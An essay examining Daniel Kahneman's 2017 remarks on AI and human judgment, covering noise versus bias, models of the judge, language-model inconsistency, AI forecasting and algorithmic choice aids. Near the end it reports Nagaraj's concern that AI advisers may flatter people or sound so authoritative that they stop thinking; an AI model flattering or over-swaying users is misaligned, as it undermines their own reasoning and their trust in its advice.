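# Daniel Kahneman's 2017 remarks on what artificial intelligence could do better than people

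## What did Kahneman say, and what was he answering?

Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024) was a psychologist who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for his research on how people make judgments and decisions. With Amos Tversky he created prospect theory, a mathematical description of how people weigh risky options, and their experiments made "bias" a standard explanation for human error. In September 2017 Kahneman gave a short talk in Toronto about artificial intelligence. He argued that human judgment is so erratic that machines will easily improve on it, and said he saw no reason to reserve any task for people.

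The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, was holding its first conference on the economics of AI. The organisers, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, wanted a research agenda more than finished research. In their invitation, quoted in the *Introduction* to the volume that followed, they asked economists to think back to 1995, just before the internet transformed industry, and imagine what a gathering of leading economists could have planned then. Thirty leading economists would now do the same for AI, looking twenty years ahead.

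Each paper had a discussant, a person assigned to comment on it. The programme, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists Kahneman as the discussant for a paper by Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist at Caltech, at 8:30 a.m. on 14 September. The day before, the three organisers had presented their own paper on prediction and judgment, and the evening had ended with a dinner panel of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. Much of what Kahneman said was a reply to that first day.

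### What Camerer proposed

Camerer (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*, puts forward three ideas that he calls highly speculative. One is that machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules a person wrote, can discover new variables that affect choice. Another is that human judgment resembles machine learning done badly, because people overfit, which means they treat chance patterns in past cases as real.

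Camerer's remaining idea is about how firms use the technology. A recommender system like Netflix's makes up for a viewer's limited attention and memory by predicting whether she will like a film she has never heard of. But a seller who can infer what a customer wants can also infer what she would pay, and charge her that. Camerer expects personal prices to hurt habitual buyers and help shrewd ones who learn to seem unlikely to buy. Kahneman did not respond to this idea, and he may not have heard it that morning. Camerer's slides, *AI and behavioral economics* (2017), cover only new variables and overfitting.

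Camerer supported his claim about new variables with a bargaining experiment. Two players had ten seconds to divide an amount between $1 and $6, which only one of them knew. They bargained by moving cursors along a number line, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Game theory predicts how often players should fail to agree for each amount, regardless of what they do while bargaining. The computer recorded both cursors every 25 milliseconds, so a learning program could also use details such as how far apart the cursors were, how long it had been since the last concession, and how big that concession was. Predictions from these details alone were about as accurate as predictions from the amount alone. Using both was substantially more accurate, so the way people bargained contained information that the theory leaves out.

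His other example went differently. Peysakhovich and Naecker (2017), in *Using methods from machine learning to evaluate behavioral models of choice*, proposed using machine learning as a ceiling: if a flexible program predicts no better than a theory, the theory has probably missed little in those data. In the part of the study that Camerer reports, 315 online participants stated what they would pay for gambles with two possible prizes and some chance of nothing. The program started from five numbers describing each gamble, added their squares, and then multiplied these ten together in pairs and threes, for 175 variables in all. Prospect theory, in the simple form tested, values a gamble as

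π(p₁)·u(x₁) + π(p₂)·u(x₂),

where x is a prize and p its probability. One parameter sets how the value u grows with the prize, and one sets how far the weight π that people give a probability departs from the probability itself. On answers held back for testing, the two-parameter theory and the 175-variable program had almost exactly the same error. Machine learning had only matched a theory that Kahneman helped to write.

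The tie did not extend to gambles with unknown probabilities. For those, Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, lists the same study among the cases where existing models fell far short. With more data, machine learning also did better than prospect theory at predicting choices between gambles. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles, over thirty times as many as the largest earlier dataset. A neural network with no theory built in picked the more popular gamble in 84.8 percent of problems, against 82.3 percent for a version of prospect theory that let the computer choose the shape of its two curves. The network did better because the value people put on a gamble depends on what the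 other gamble offers. This does not overturn the earlier tie, since choosing between gambles is a different task from pricing one, but it does show that prospect theory missed something about how people choose.

### The remarks in order

Kahneman (2019) begins *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* by admitting that he could not understand most of the first day's talks. He calls himself an outsider, and he makes his claims as someone who had studied human judgment but had not built or tested AI systems.

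Kahneman liked the idea of searching for new variables. He said the bar for publishable work in psychology is very low. Researchers count a theory as confirmed when its predictions are statistically significant, even if it explains very little of what people do, and they write off the rest as noise. Machine learning is good at examining that remainder. He hoped it would be "a source of hypotheses", though he was not sure that the new signals would always be interesting. He was less enthusiastic about the comparison between human overconfidence and overfitting in software. He granted some similarities but thought the two come from quite different processes.

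He then said he saw no reason to set limits on what AI could do, and found it difficult to imagine that, with enough data, there would still be things only humans can do. He described the brain as a computer "made of meat", very noisy and extraordinarily efficient, with "no magic there". He thought AI's limitations at the time reflected a field at its very beginning, since deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) had taken off only eight years earlier. He added that progress kept exceeding expectations, and gave the board game Go as an example.

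In the next passage, Kahneman answered the organisers. They treated AI as a technology of prediction, which means using known information to estimate something unknown, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. They expected people to keep supplying "judgment", by which they meant knowing how much each outcome is worth. Kahneman called this evaluation. He did not see why it should be reserved for humans, and he gave noise as his reason.

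Noise, in this sense, is random variation in judgments that should be the same, as when one person judges the same case differently on two days. Bias is error that leans the same way on average across many judgments. A bathroom scale is biased if it always reads two kilos heavy, and noisy if its reading changes every time you step on it. Kahneman claimed that a program that observes a person's choices will make better choices for that person because it will be free of noise. In support, he cited what researchers call a model of the judge, which is a simple equation fitted to a clinician's many predictions, not to the true outcomes. The equation predicts the outcomes better than the clinician does.

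From this he concluded that most human errors are better viewed as random noise than as bias, and he conceded that he might be partly responsible for people's habit of blaming bias. He advised replacing humans with algorithms "whenever possible", even with mediocre ones. Where that cannot be done, he said, people should imitate an algorithm by following a disciplined, regular process.

Kahneman opened by saying that psychologists are too quick to dismiss unexplained behaviour as noise. That is in some tension with his view here that unexplained variation in people's judgments is mostly noise, and pernicious.

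The rest of his remarks were about feeling and wisdom. He thought LeCun was "probably wrong" to say that people would always prefer emotional contact with other people. He said that expressive faces, especially baby-shaped ones, easily stir emotion, and that robots will have such faces. He also said that AI already read faces better than people do, and that robots would undoubtedly be far better at predicting emotions too. He could imagine many old people preferring to be cared for by a friendly, always pleasant robot rather than by their own children.

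Kahneman ended by describing a well-known novelist who was planning a love triangle between two humans and a robot, and who had asked him how the robot would differ. He proposed that it would reason better statistically and be less taken with stories, have much higher emotional intelligence, and be wiser. He took wisdom to be broad framing, which means considering many choices and consequences together, where people tend to take each one alone. Camerer's slides had listed wisdom, accumulated over a lifetime, among the points in favour of humans, with a question at the bottom about whether machine learning could do these things too. Kahneman answered that question, whether or not he had the slide in mind. In his last sentence, he said he did not think there was "very much" that people can do and computers will never do, which is slightly weaker than saying computers will do everything people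 can.

### Did machine learning become a source of hypotheses?

This is the only hope in the remarks that later research has pursued almost exactly as Kahneman stated it. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a network to predict which defendants a judge would jail before trial. The mug shot alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Race, skin colour, age and the facial traits that psychologists already study did not explain this away.

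To learn what the network had picked up, Ludwig and Mullainathan had a program gradually alter faces to raise or lower their predicted chance of jail. Paid participants studied the resulting pairs and learned to tell, with nearly 70 percent accuracy, which face the network gave the higher chance of jail. When asked to describe the difference, many said that one face looked better groomed. A second round, with grooming held constant, produced "heavy-faced", meaning wider and puffier. Judges do release well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. Release rates differ by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming and by 7 points for heaviness, but by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and for nonviolent crimes. Both hypotheses were new to people working in a public defender's office and a legal aid society, and according to *The Measurement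 Revolution?* (2026) both survive validation on held-out data. Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim to have shown that a heavy face causes a release.

People still did the naming there, and Liang concluded in 2025 that human intuition remained essential to turning such output into hypotheses. In June 2026 two systems did without it. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, set language-model agents to propose rival theories of how people choose between products rated by several experts. The agents designed experiments on which the theories disagreed, ran them on people recruited online, and rewrote the weaker theory. They came up with a regularity nobody had reported for this task: choices become less sensitive to a rating as the rating rises. A preregistered study with new participants confirmed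 it. (Prospect theory has long made a similar claim about money.)

Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *auto-psych*, built a similar system to study which sequences of coin flips look random to people. They started it with four theories from the literature. In one, adapted from a 1972 paper by Kahneman and Tversky, people compare a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness. Three separate runs each found a model that fitted better than all four, though the margin was narrow in one run. The best model, a more flexible version of the prototype theory, captured 83 percent of the variance that any model could explain.

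So the hope was justified. Kahneman's reservation also still holds, because a puffy face is a new signal but nobody has yet turned it into a theory. The two automated systems worked on small laboratory tasks that psychologists had chosen and for which they had supplied starting theories.

### From the talk to the book

Gans posted a video of the talk on his blog on 22 September 2017, under the title *Kahneman on AI versus Humans*. He wrote that Kahneman was there to comment on Camerer's paper but spent much of his time on whether AI would replace humans, a subject on which Kahneman had "definite opinions". One reader, a self-described huge fan, objected that a robot would have more information but could never be humane. The reader noted that people had carried the wounded away in taxis and trucks after the mass shooting in Las Vegas that autumn, and supposed that a robot would have refused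 to do so for lack of seat belts.

The economist Brad DeLong labelled the video a must-watch on 23 September and posted a rough transcript, *Danny Kahneman on AI versus Humans*, on Equitable Growth. The 2019 volume describes its text as "slightly edited". Most of the edits only tidy the wording, but a few affect the meaning.

| Passage | Rough transcript, 2017 | Printed text, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
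| A program that chooses for a person | possible "even without AI" | possible "with AI" |
| How long Go took, against a forecast of ten years | "eight months" | "less by an order of magnitude" |
| Bias | He grants that bias exists, then turns to noise | No such concession |
| A robot that has learned enough | He does not see how it "will not be wiser" | "it will be wiser" |

The first row matters most. Kahneman's evidence for the choosing program was the equation fitted to clinicians' judgments, which requires no AI, so the spoken wording suits his argument better. He was praising consistency, which even a very simple program can have. The printed wording turns this into a claim about what AI makes possible. The transcript does contain errors, with "noggin" where the book has "jargon" and question marks in place of LeCun's name, but a transcriber is unlikely to have misheard "with" as "even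 without".

Both versions exaggerate a little about Go. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading Go programs, guessed that a machine would need perhaps ten years to beat a top player without a handicap. AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the European professional Fan Hui by five games to none in October 2015, 17 months after Coulom's guess. CNRS News reported soon afterwards that the field had not expected this for another ten years or so. AlphaGo defeated the world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, 22 months after the guess. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) places that win a decade ahead of many experts' expectations. An order of magnitude less than ten years would be 12 months, and "eight months" is right only for a forecaster who was still saying ten years in early 2015. Kahneman was still right that the forecasts were much too long.

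Kahneman's comment closes the volume, and Agrawal and colleagues quote its last sentence near the start of their introduction. They present it as a blunt summary of the possibility of artificial general intelligence, a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence, though they say no chapter focuses on that subject. At the end of the introduction, they call the comment "brief and insightful" and describe its tone as optimistic. They do not mention that he had disagreed with their own chapter about who should do the evaluating.

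## Does a machine judge better because it is free of noise?

Kahneman argued that machines can judge better than people because they are more consistent. An equation gives the same answer to the same case every time, so even a crude one can beat a person who knows more but whose answers vary. Nobody seriously disputes that people are inconsistent or that inconsistency makes them less accurate. Kahneman said it accounts for most of their error, but how much it accounts for is still an open question.

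### What noise costs

Statisticians usually measure error by squaring each miss and averaging the squares. When someone estimates the same quantity many times, this mean squared error splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the estimates, roughly how far they tend to fall from their own average. Suppose a mechanic's estimates for a certain repair are 2 hours too long on average, with noise of 4 hours. Her mean squared error is 2² + 4² = 20. Giving her average estimate every time would eliminate the noise and reduce this to 4. Eliminating only the bias would reduce it to 16. An equation with twice her bias but no noise would also score 16, still better than her 20, which is why Kahneman could recommend even mediocre algorithms.

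A machine can easily be free of noise and still be wrong. A bathroom scale stuck at 70 kilos always gives the same reading. If the people who step on it average 70 kilos, the scale is also unbiased on average, but it is wrong about nearly everyone's weight. People can make the same kind of error by consistently relying on the wrong clues. Such errors are neither noise nor average bias, and they matter a great deal.

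Camerer describes a crude equation that predicted how faculty would rate PhD students at the University of Oregon better than the admissions committee did. The psychologist Robyn Dawes put applicants' test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of their undergraduate colleges on a common scale and gave them equal weight. The result correlated 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The committee's own ratings correlated 0.19. Camerer points out that the data were poor. Dawes could study only the 111 students who got in and stayed, and some of the professors had probably rated the same people twice.

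### The model of the judge

Kahneman called the success of the "model of the judge" fundamental, where the "judge" is anyone who makes the judgment. This finding is stranger, because the model is an equation fitted only to a person's judgments, yet it goes on to outperform that person. Goldberg (1970) explained why this could happen in *Man Versus Model of Man*. A clinician has a strategy that is at least partly sound, but boredom, fatigue and illness make him apply it inconsistently. An equation fitted to many of his judgments captures the strategy and leaves out the inconsistency.

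Goldberg tested this on data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, and rated each profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. All the patients had a clear diagnosis, either psychotic or neurotic, and Goldberg treated that diagnosis as correct. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear equation that predicted the ratings from the 11 test scores in a profile.

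| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Equation fitted to one psychologist (average of 29) | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Equation fitted to that average rating | 0.33 |
| Three test scores added, two subtracted | 0.44 |
| Best linear equation for the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

The equation was more accurate than the psychologist it was modeled on in 86 percent of cases. When Goldberg built the equations from only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the remaining patients, they were still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons. So the effect is real, but the improvement from 0.28 to 0.31 is small.

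### When the person wins

Goldberg used a formula called the lens model equation to work out when a model of the judge should win. It splits a person's accuracy, or achievement, into parts:

achievement = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- Achievement is the correlation between the person's judgments and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is how well the best linear equation predicts the outcomes from the available clues.
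- Rₛ is how well a linear equation predicts the person's judgments from the same clues. Researchers call it consistency.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two equations. It is high when the person weighs the clues as they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive when the person has valid knowledge that the linear equation misses.

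Replacing a person with the model of her judgments sets Rₛ to 1, which removes the second term and leaves an accuracy of G·Rₑ. If she has G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.6, Rₛ = 0.7 and C = 0, her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38, and her model's is 0.54. But replacing her also loses whatever she knows that the model doesn't include. If that knowledge raises C above about 0.28, she is more accurate than the model.

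For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. Those values put the break-even point for C at about 0.13, so the model is slightly more accurate than the psychologist. Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists cancels much of their individual inconsistency, which raises Rₛ to 0.89 and leaves little for the model to correct. The break-even point falls to about 0.09 and C is 0.13, so the averaged judgments are more accurate than their model.

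The result has held up over many tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. Average achievement was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for their models. These figures come from the working paper; the published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy as G·Rₑ instead of testing them on new cases, and assumed C was zero where a paper gave no value for it.

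They also found that experts had more of the knowledge that equations miss: C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Putting the experts' average values into the lens equation gives about 0.48 for the expert and 0.50 for the model, which is nearly a tie. (Averages of averages make this a rough guide only.)

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), a later meta-analysis, found a similar result. It included only tasks that resembled real decisions and excluded studies that gave people feedback. The model did better than people in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the confidence interval for experts included zero. After correcting a subset of the studies for measurement error, Kaufmann and Wittmann found an overall gain of 0.23 and no clear evidence that expertise makes a difference.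 Insurance managers were better than their models at predicting which salesmen would succeed, and people and models did equally well on four weather-forecasting tasks.

### Is most error noise?

Kahneman's conclusion that noise matters more than bias goes further than this research supports, because a correlation cannot detect bias in his sense. If a psychologist rated every patient two steps too psychotic, the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses would stay the same. Goldberg's data could not contain this bias anyway, because the psychologists had to spread their ratings over the scale in a fixed pattern.

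A model of the judge also keeps the judge's bias. A standard linear equation fitted to someone's ratings reproduces their average rating, even if it is too high or too low, and copies any mistaken beliefs about which clues matter. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who pointed out in 1965 that a model will reproduce any misconception the judges share. A program that learned to choose for a person by watching her choices would have the same problem.

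The table above suggests that most of the error in Goldberg's study came from weighing the clues incorrectly. Removing one psychologist's inconsistency raised accuracy by 0.03, and weighing the clues correctly as well would have raised it by another 0.15. Dawes's admissions committee shows the same pattern. According to Camerer, a model of the committee scored 0.25, up from the committee's 0.19, while equal weights scored 0.48. In both cases, applying people's own strategy more consistently helped only a little.

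Only some of the variation in a person's judgments that the equation fails to predict is noise. In his 1981 dissertation, Camerer looked at the few studies that had asked people to judge the same cases twice. Only about 40 percent of the leftover variation was unreliable. The rest recurred when people judged the cases again, though it may still have been useless for predicting outcomes. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalyzes Meehl's data and finds that equations that account for the scatter among a patient's scores fit the clinicians' ratings better than a linear equation does. So some of what looks like inconsistency in a linear analysis comes from people following a more complicated rule.

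Kahneman later expanded his argument about noise into a book, *Noise* (2021), written with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Its main evidence comes from noise audits, in which professionals judge the same cases independently. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters' premiums for the same risk to differ by about 10 percent, but the median difference was 55 percent. The book also reanalyses a study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by more than three and a half years on average.

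These numbers are alarming for anyone awaiting sentencing, but an audit measures disagreement without reference to the right answer, so it can't be used to work out what share of the total error is noise. It also measures disagreement between people, whereas the 2017 argument was about one person answering the same question differently. *Noise* counts stable differences between people as noise too, and treats them as generally the larger part. Removing those differences would take a single rule for everyone, because a separate model for each underwriter would preserve them.

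Sunstein has since put more emphasis on bias. *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) argues that algorithms tend to outperform people because they do not show noise and are often free from cognitive biases. Sunstein and Reisch do not say that noise matters more than bias.

### Should algorithms replace people whenever possible?

Kahneman's advice is well supported as a default, even if he is wrong about noise. Equations fitted to real outcomes correct bad weighting of evidence as well as inconsistency. Kaufmann and Wittmann cite a review of 136 medical and psychological studies in which such methods typically did as well as people or better, though people did better in some.

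Replacing people with algorithms "whenever possible" goes too far. Camerer reports a 1990 study by Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch of managers who forecast product sales and how many customers would redeem coupons. The part of the managers' forecasts that a statistical model could not account for correlated about 0.30 with the outcomes. Averaging the managers' forecasts with the model's worked substantially better than using the model alone.

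When nobody has outcome data, averaging several people's judgments may work better than modeling one person's. Goldberg thought pooling might generally be more powerful, but it takes more of the experts' time because everyone has to judge every case. As a compromise when that time is scarce, he proposed modeling the pooled judgment, which lost only 0.02 in his data.

People also object to uniform rules for reasons other than accuracy. Many federal judges disliked the mandatory sentencing guidelines that followed a 1984 law, because the guidelines kept them from weighing an offender's circumstances. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. *Noise* takes this kind of objection seriously but argues that people overlook the unfairness of a sentence that depends on which judge is available. Sunstein and Reisch found that people split about evenly when asked to choose between a human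 and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

### Are people badly built learning machines?

Camerer explained bad judgment differently, saying that we are "born to overfit". Adding variables to a program improves its fit to past cases, but too many make it less accurate on new ones. Good programmers therefore force their programs to ignore most variables. People hate ignoring variables. Camerer says he has never persuaded a graduate admissions committee to calculate a statistical score, even to weed out hopeless applications.

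Camerer's main evidence is an experiment that Stuart Oskamp published in 1965. Eight experienced clinical psychologists and 24 students read about a real person in four stages, starting with three sentences and ending with about five pages. After each stage they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his personality. Guessing would have got 20 percent right. Their accuracy went from 26 to 28 percent, while their confidence rose from 33 to 53 percent. Camerer thinks this widening gap between confidence and accuracy resembles the growing gap between a program's accuracy on old cases and on new ones.

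He adds a story about learning from mistakes. An admissions director believes that musicians make good students, and then a punk drummer drops out. She decides that drummers are an exception, rather than lowering her opinion of musicians. A colleague with the same experience decides that punks are the exception. Both feel wiser, but they now agree less than before.

Kahneman objected that human and software overconfidence arise differently, but he did not say how. Oskamp's experiment offers some support for his objection. Overfitting requires past cases with known outcomes, and Oskamp's participants read about one person and had no known outcomes to fit. Their confidence must have come from another source, or from past experience that the experiment did not measure.

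Camerer proposed training a program badly on purpose, for instance by letting it use too many variables, to see whether its predictions resemble people's. Matching people's average level of overconfidence would prove little, since many processes could produce it. The program would need to make errors on the same cases as people and improve under the same conditions.

Two other comparisons would help separate the views. One is to ask the same question twice. An overfitted equation gives the same wrong answer both times, so overfitting can explain why the two admissions directors disagree with each other, but not why one of them disagrees with herself. The other is to repeat old information in new words. A variable that duplicates another doesn't improve a linear equation's fit, so on Camerer's account repetition should not make people more confident. Tversky and Kahneman had argued in *Judgment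 under Uncertainty* (1974) that it does, and if they were right, overfitting is at most part of the explanation.

### Is today's AI free of noise?

Kahneman's evidence came from fixed equations, which always answer the same case the same way. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so their answers can vary. Turning the randomness down does not fully solve this. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) asked several models the same two-choice questions about made-up words three times. GPT-4o, by then an old model, gave the same answer all three times on only about a third of the questions, compared with the quarter expected from coin flips. Models that run on a company's servers varied somewhat even at the setting meant to make them predictable. Some of the inconsistency may have another source, though, since a smaller model run deterministically was unanimous on only 49 to 58 percent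 of the items.

The best current models are far steadier, but not free of noise. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

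Part of that fall is arithmetic, since anyone who is right 97 percent of the time, with mistakes falling at random, will get four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The score also mixes noise with sensitivity to wording, because a program that always answers the same wording the same way could still fail one of the variants. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models get easy questions wrong. The test still shows that a highly capable program can give a wrong answer to something it usually gets right, which is the fault Kahneman found in people.

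Noise has not stopped AI from catching up with very good human judges. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents are now also statistically level with skilled human forecasters on another test, ForecastBench. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

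This supports Kahneman's optimism about machines more than his explanation for it. Both sides in Wilson's comparison were teams, so averaging had already removed much of the noise from the human forecasts. Pooling may have given the humans a considerable advantage, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot when ranked individually, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Averaging more bots did not always help. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best did, because including weak forecasters adds their mistakes as well as cancelling their noise.

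## Who decides what an outcome is worth? Kahneman and the other discussants

Before a forecast can guide a decision, someone has to work out how good or bad each outcome would be. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, assume that people will keep doing this. Kahneman used his argument about noise to challenge that assumption. Two other discussants, the economists Andrea Prat and Patrick Francois, left more of this work to people than Kahneman did.

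### The bank's problem

Agrawal and colleagues use the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. If the bank knows whether the payment is legitimate, it knows what to do. Usually it knows only the odds of fraud, so it also needs to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer and how much by approving a fraudulent payment.

If a wrongly refused payment costs the bank $20 in goodwill and a missed fraud costs it $200, the bank should refuse a payment whenever the chance of fraud is above 9 percent. If a wrong refusal instead costs $100, because offended customers move to another bank, the threshold rises to 33 percent. The bank should refuse a payment with a 20 percent chance of fraud in the first case and approve it in the second, and it cannot find out which case it is in by improving its fraud detection.

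Economists normally assume that the decision maker already knows these payoffs. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, she must spend time working them out. They wrote that this requires human understanding and "is not a prediction problem", because apart from some rudimentary experiments in closed settings, AI had no way to work out what people value. A footnote adds that reading the results as a claim about what humans do better depends on the model's assumption that only humans can evaluate payoffs.

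### What prediction and evaluation are worth

The model has two actions and two possible states of the world. Take a safe action that always pays 7 and a risky one that pays either 10 or 0, with equal chance in each state. State 1 has a probability of 0.6. Prediction reveals which state will arise, and evaluation reveals what the risky action pays in a given state. (These numbers are only an illustration, but they satisfy the model's assumptions.) If S is the safe payoff, R the high risky payoff and v the chance that the risky action pays R in a given state, then

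- prediction alone gives S = 7
- costless evaluation alone gives v²R + (1 − v²)S = 7.75
- both together give vR + (1 − v)S = 8.5.

Prediction alone doesn't help the decision maker here. She learns which state is coming, but the risky action still pays 5 on average in that state, so she plays safe, as she would have done anyway. With evaluation alone, she finds one time in four that the risky action pays 10 in both states, and takes it. If it pays 10 in only one state, her chance of getting the 10 is at most 60 percent, so the risky action is worth at most 6 on average and she plays safe. With both prediction and evaluation, she only has to evaluate the state that will arise, and she takes the risky action if it pays 10 there, which happens half the time.

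So prediction adds nothing for someone who cannot evaluate and 0.75 for someone who can do so without effort. Evaluation usually takes effort, which the model represents as a delay that reduces the decision maker's payoff. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for the same numbers.

| Share of the payoff left after the wait to evaluate one state | Best result without prediction | Best result with prediction | What prediction adds |
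|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 7.00 | 7.65 | 0.65 |
| 94% | 7.05 | 7.99 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 7.75 | 8.50 | 0.75 |

Two things are complements if improving one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. In this example, prediction and evaluation are complements until the share reaches about 94 percent, and substitutes after that. When evaluation is slow, prediction saves the decision maker from spending time on a state that never arises. When evaluation is very quick, she is willing to evaluate both states without a prediction, so a further improvement in evaluation helps her with both. If she had a prediction, it would help her with only one.

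Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and evaluation are generally complements as long as evaluation is not too difficult, though their proof also requires that it not be too easy. They expect a lower price for prediction to make human evaluation more valuable, and in much of the model's range it does make evaluation more valuable. The restriction to human evaluation comes from the footnote. The arithmetic doesn't require a person to do the evaluating, and if a machine could do it, the extra demand would go to the machine.

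They partly allow for this themselves. They point out that self-driving cars are possible because engineers can write down in advance what a car should do in each situation. They speculate that machines will handle the most common situations, where somebody already knows the best action, and the rarest, where nobody knows and the machine would follow a default rule. People would decide in the situations in between, at least until someone had studied their decisions closely enough to program those too.

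### A program that watches a person choose

Kahneman thought machines could take over evaluation more directly, with his noise-free program that learns from a person's choices. It would help anyone whose choices vary randomly around what she wants. She might need it if she picks a worse pension fund whenever she is tired, but not to choose between two brands of coffee she likes about equally.

The model rules out such a program by assumption. The decision maker loses whatever she learns about payoffs as soon as she acts, so she never builds up a record that anyone could learn from. Agrawal and colleagues treat this as a starting point and consider accumulated experience in another paper. Kahneman's objection is therefore a good one for decisions that people make repeatedly.

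His evidence doesn't carry over so easily, though. The equation that beat the clinicians was tested against the patients' diagnoses, which did not depend on the clinicians' judgments. There is no such independent standard for what a person wants. If a program and its owner disagree about which flat she should rent, the program's greater consistency doesn't show that it is right.

It would also copy her mistakes. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, write the problem as

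ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X),

where D is what a person chooses, X stands for her preferences and circumstances, and D* is what she would choose if she had all the information available at the time, understood it, and thought carefully. Ordinary recommender systems assume that the error ε averages out to zero for people in similar circumstances. In other words, they assume that people choose correctly apart from noise. Kahneman's program needs the same assumption, which is an odd one for him to make, since he had spent much of his career documenting errors that do not average out.

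Some of these errors are large. In an analysis of New York City data that Ludwig and colleagues cite, 47 percent of people who received a court summons for a low-level offence failed to appear. When researchers redesigned the form so that the time and place stood near the top, failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points. Many of those people had not been expressing a preference, but a program observing their behaviour might infer that they preferred to skip court. In another study, 85 percent of students said they would spend the last tenth of a research budget on a plane that was already worse than a competitor's. Most students in a second group, who were not told about the money already spent, refused. A noise-free program trained on the first group's answers would repeat their mistake every time.

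Ludwig and colleagues warn that predicting people's behaviour more accurately may simply amplify such mistakes. One remedy is to infer what people want from their behaviour, but that requires exact models of their errors. Psychologists know, for instance, that people expect a run of heads to end, but not exactly how that expectation grows with the length of the run.

The other remedy is to help people reach their own considered choice, which Ludwig and colleagues call reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. Their model is a savings scheme called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees first talked to a financial consultant. Of those who did, 28 percent raised their savings at once, 56 percent chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16 percent chose no increase. A good adviser would not have wanted them all to make the same choice. Ludwig and colleagues think software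 could give this kind of help cheaply to everyone. They show a language model rewriting a confusing summons and two credit card offers in plain English, but they did not test whether this helped anyone choose better.

It is also hard to know when someone has reached a considered choice. They suggest offering her new arguments and framings to see whether she changes her mind. This test would identify people who are easily swayed but not those who are stubbornly wrong, and they call it imperfect.

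Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, accepts the general aim but thinks it leaves out regret. A choice can pass every test when a person makes it and still seem like a mistake to her at seventy. Ludwig and colleagues exclude such regret by definition, since they count only what she could have known at the time. Nagaraj also worries that AI advisers may flatter people, or sound so authoritative that people stop thinking. And people value a choice more when they feel they made it themselves, so a program that chose better for someone could still leave her less satisfied.

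Nagaraj tried the idea on two AI agents choosing between a practical car and a luxury one. He had built one to be tempted by the luxury car against its own deeper preference. A general reminder to be practical did not help it, but a prompt to reflect on its own values did. The result is weak evidence about people, because he had chosen the agent's deeper preference in advance, and nobody knows what a human buyer's is.

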